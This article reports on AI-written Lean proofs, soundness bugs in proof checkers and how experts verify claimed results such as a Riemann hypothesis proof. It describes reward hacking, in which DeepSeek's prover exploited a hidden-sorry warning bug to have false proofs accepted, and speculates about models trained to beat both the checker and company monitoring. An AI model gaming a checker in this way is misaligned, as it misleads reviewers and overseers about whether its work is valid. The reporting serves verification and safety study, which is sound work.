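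Candle could not have checked Kumar's file, because it implements a different logic and does not read Lean proofs. To use it, mathematicians would have to prove their theorems again in higher-order logic, without Mathlib. A few years ago, that much work would have ruled Candle out for most of them. But Hales notes that people have now completed AI formalizations in several proof assistants, including 130,000 lines of topology that Josef Urban's project produced in two weeks in a system based on set theory.

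## Could an AI-written false proof get past expert reviewers?

Kumar's proof is not known to have fooled anyone, but AI models have become much better at finding the kind of bug it used. Even so, a false proof of a famous conjecture would be unlikely to survive two days of expert review, because reviewers can now run several strong checkers on it within hours. A valid proof of a subtly wrong statement is more likely to get past reviewers, because proof checkers do not detect that mistake.

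### How well models find soundness bugs

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False in several proof checkers. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel.

The model found no bugs in Lean's kernel, but the bug behind Kumar's proof was already there in March. The model presumably missed nanoda's projection bug too, since Chen reported it only in July.

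Four months after Stérin's experiment, Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find his bug in Lean's official kernel. The bug gave attackers no new capability because, according to the Lean Language Reference, a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Kumar's proof and Selsam's audits followed within weeks. These searches differed in more than the choice of model, so they don't measure progress precisely, but the number of bugs they found in Lean's kernel rose from none in March to several by the end of August.

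People also find such bugs without trying to attack Lean. Trail of Bits found the string bug behind its false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

Breitner writes that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over many years, and that the short spike in 2026 also affected other proof assistants. The spike is partly good news, because a kernel is a small program with a limited number of bugs, and a model can't use a bug that someone has already fixed.

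### When Lean's verdict is the reward

In all these cases, a person had asked a model to look for mistakes. A model might also learn to exploit a checker because its training rewards doing so.

AI companies like to train models on Lean proofs because Lean can grade them without human help. The model writes many attempts at a theorem, Lean checks them, and each accepted attempt gets a reward. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the rewarded ones. An attempt that Lean wrongly accepts gets the same reward as a real proof. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard theorem succeeds once in 10,000 tries, while a trick succeeds once in 100. Training will then reinforce the trick a hundred times for every real proof. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is specification gaming that happens during training.

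An AI-written false proof has already got past expert reviewers with Lean, though the bug was outside the kernel. In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model for writing Lean proofs in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 university competition problems written in Lean, the large model solved 49. The small one solved 13 that the large one had not, an odd result for a model about a hundredth of the size. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, presented this as "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". It noted that the small model often used two items on cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, from Lean's library, and that the large model's output contained neither.

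At least part of this skill was a way around the checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces it to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. When `apply?` finds only suggestions, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`, and Lean normally warns the user. In versions before 4.20.0, a mismatch between universe levels could suppress the warning. Cardinal numbers in Lean carry universe levels, so the cardinal functions the small model often used probably triggered the bug. The paper reports at least three proofs from DeepSeek's models that depended on the bug, two of them PutnamBench solutions by the small model. DeepSeek corrected its results in a second version of its paper, according to *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a rival system.

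The small model still does this on an unpatched version of Lean. Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran it on PutnamBench and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. They discarded 4 proofs when the model made 32 attempts at each problem, and 8 when it made 128. When a search program guided the attempts, they discarded 11 and 19 respectively, though they do not claim that the search caused the increase. None of the discarded proofs contained the word `sorry`, but all depended on `sorryAx`.

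In one documented case, a model cheated a Lean-based test without anyone asking it to. Rewarding whatever passes is enough to produce such cheating, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The cheating was easy to catch with `#print axioms` or Comparator once someone looked.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward." Training can reinforce only what the model tries. A model that writes Lean will eventually type `apply?`, but it would almost never stumble on Kumar's exploit, which needed a malformed data type, a metaprogram to deliver it and a mismatched projection in exactly the right place. A model would have to search for something like that deliberately. The audits showed that current models can do so when asked, but it is uncertain whether training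 would lead one to do it unasked.

No comparable case involving Lean's kernel is on record, and Breitner had still seen none in early December. Max, one of the two bettors, wonders whether reward hacking first exposed some of the soundness bugs that OpenAI reported. He offers no evidence, and de Moura describes Selsam's work as deliberate help for the Lean FRO.

Kumar's repository does not show whether the model cheated unprompted, because nobody has published what he asked it to do. Evidence of unprompted cheating would be a record of a session in which someone asked a model to work honestly on the Collatz conjecture and it attacked Lean instead.

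### The $256 bet

Max and his opponent, Thomas, agree that people will find more soundness bugs in Lean and that AI systems will try to use them. Their bet is about whether experts would notice. Max wins if all of the following happens within a year of their announcement:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof.
- People discuss it on Lean's Zulip forum, for example because it claims to settle an important question, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it.
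- The proof passes Comparator.
- It nevertheless takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed. The flaw can be a subtle error in the statement or the use of a subtle bug in Lean, in a broad sense of "bug".

The stake is $256, which the loser will give to a charity of the winner's choice. The bet is still open. Their announcement mentions `lean-inductive-models`, which Breitner made public on 17 August 2026, so the bet's one-year term should run until at least mid-August 2027. No proof that meets the terms had appeared by early December.

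The terms do not specify whether the 48 hours begin when the proof appears or when the experts start reading. Three days passed between Kumar's post and Gopinathan's bug report, but Max does not count this as a success because he says everyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating. The terms also do not specify whether Comparator has to run nanoda. A false proof accepted only by the official kernel could therefore qualify, though it would be unlikely to last 48 hours once someone tried a second checker.

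Max argues that companies have a financial incentive to train models on tasks that a computer can grade. He thinks Lean proofs are the best such task, but reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and he expects the cheating to become hard to spot as models improve. A model rewarded in training for beating both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many people too.

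His background in computer security also makes him doubt that anyone can close every gap. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Careful programming cannot rule out a hardware fault. The example is a fair warning but gives his side of the bet little support, because dozens of people may check an important proof on different machines, and a memory error would have to affect all of them in the same way.

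Thomas writes and reviews the kind of metaprograms that such an attack would probably use for a living, and in his experience they are easy to spot. Code that interferes with how Lean processes a proof has to use a few distinctive features. An author can move the suspicious part but can't leave it out, and a reviewer can often find those features with a text search.

He also argues that exploits are brittle, because a malformed object that passes the kernel may still cause problems when someone examines it in one of the many other ways Lean offers. If a proof has passed Comparator, reviewers can load the exported file into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect every definition without running any of the author's code.

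### Writing a declaration back as source

The Collatz exploit is Thomas's best example, because its malformed data type does not compile when someone converts it back to ordinary Lean source. A program could convert every declaration in a project this way and list the ones that fail to compile.

In July, this test would have led even a reviewer who knew nothing about nested types directly to the fault. It would not expose a bug that ordinary source code could trigger, because the bad declaration would then compile normally.

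Honest declarations can also fail, because the text Lean prints for a complicated expression does not always compile again. This becomes a serious problem in large projects. The exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 1,468,418 declarations. If one honest declaration in a thousand failed the test, reviewers would have to sort through nearly 1,500 false alarms.

Thomas thinks the main danger is size. He thinks people can audit a short exploit in a short file quite well, but a model can write 100 million lines, and an exploit of any length is much harder to find in a file that long. Nobody will read that much code, so his case depends on reviewers having good tools.

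### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Kumar's theorem had the right statement but an invalid proof. A valid proof can also mislead people if it proves something other than the theorem its author announces.

Such mistakes are common. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five widely used collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems counting all 13 published versions. Their software flagged 4,833 possible faults. Many are duplicates or false alarms, but for 398 the software produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample. The person who translated one linear algebra exercise left out the condition that the space has finite dimension. Other statements were wrong because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

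One combinatorics problem asked about the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but Lean's definition made it trivial to prove that a smaller number was a period. Nothing could satisfy the hypotheses, so a model could "solve" the problem by pointing out the contradiction.

These collections had been public for some time, and researchers were using them to score AI systems, which is good reason to think a subtle misstatement could survive for 48 hours.

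Research-level theorems are harder to check because their statements can depend on many new definitions. Buzzard, who writes the Xena blog, discusses the AI company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem is, roughly, that every finite simple group either belongs to one of the families on a known list or is one of 26 exceptions. Its Lean statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them absent from Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptions.

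He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. This is sensible up to a point, because if a definition accidentally left out a group, the theorem would be false and the proof should fail. But if a definition accidentally let in too many groups, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake.

An error of this sort looks like Max's best chance of winning, because the bet covers misstated theorems and Thomas admits he has thought less about them. Someone would still have to find the error eventually. If nobody ever did, Max would lose even though the experts had been fooled.

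Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

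Even when the theorem in Lean matches the written one, the Lean proof may differ from the written proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an OpenAI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was still wrong.

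Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They argue that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, but that mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's intermediate results still have to referee them in the usual way. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

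### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before believing a theorem because of its Lean code, especially when an AI wrote the code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them and describes how they apply to the proof that Alpöge published on 20 November. Kumar's repository passes the first three.

| Question | Kumar's repository | Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
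|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Yes, going by Paulson's description | Yes, it is Mathlib's own definition |
| Does the code compile? | Yes | Yes, dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | As far as Lean could tell, with no `sorry` | Yes, two comparison tools agreed |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | It exploits a bug | Valid, according to every checker that completed a run |

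The answer to the last question can depend on how recent the reviewer's checkers are, as the week-old copy of nanoda showed in July.

Compiling an AI-written project may require powerful hardware and security precautions. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He also used a sandbox, because code written by an AI could in principle delete his files.

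### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof, which he produced with Claude, was a severe test of these methods. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reviewers could not follow the argument in a few days, so they concentrated on the statement and the checkers.

The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already contained a one-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis. It says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. Experts had examined this definition long before anyone had a proof, which ruled out the approach that looks most promising for Max.

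The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published results the same evening. His page, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists what he had run by 22:05 UTC:

- All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms.
- His copy of Mathlib was identical, byte for byte, to the official one, so nobody had altered a definition there.
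- Lean's kernel accepted every file when he ran it again.
- Nanoda accepted the exported proof after 27 minutes and 42 seconds.
- Con-leche accepted it after 3 minutes and 15 seconds, and separately confirmed that the theorems matched the intended statements.
- Lean4lean accepted every file, although five hit a time limit and needed a second run with a higher one.

Comparator was still running. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had declined to process the proof because they did not support one of its data types. Sutherland said this was not a rejection, and the newer version of con-leche supported the type.

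By the following afternoon the remaining checks had finished. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared all four of Buzzard's criteria satisfied and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Comparator had confirmed the statement, and con-ron and several third-party checkers written in different programming languages had now also checked the proof. All the proof checkers worked from an exported file, so malicious code in the original could not affect them.

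Claude had an unusually large role. It helped produce the proof, wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and ran Sutherland's checks through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. For readers suspicious of that role, the best reassurance is the work that did not depend on Claude, such as Bailey's nanoda. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves and got the same exported file.

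The whole process took about a day, half the time Max's false proof would have to survive. A copy of Kumar's trick hidden in the 17 million lines would have failed several of these checks, so nobody would have needed to find it by reading.

Speed like this depends on the proof being small enough for the checkers. De Moura mentions a repository for a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, that already has more than 50 million lines, about three times as many as Alpöge's. The checkers might still be running after 48 hours on a false proof of that size.
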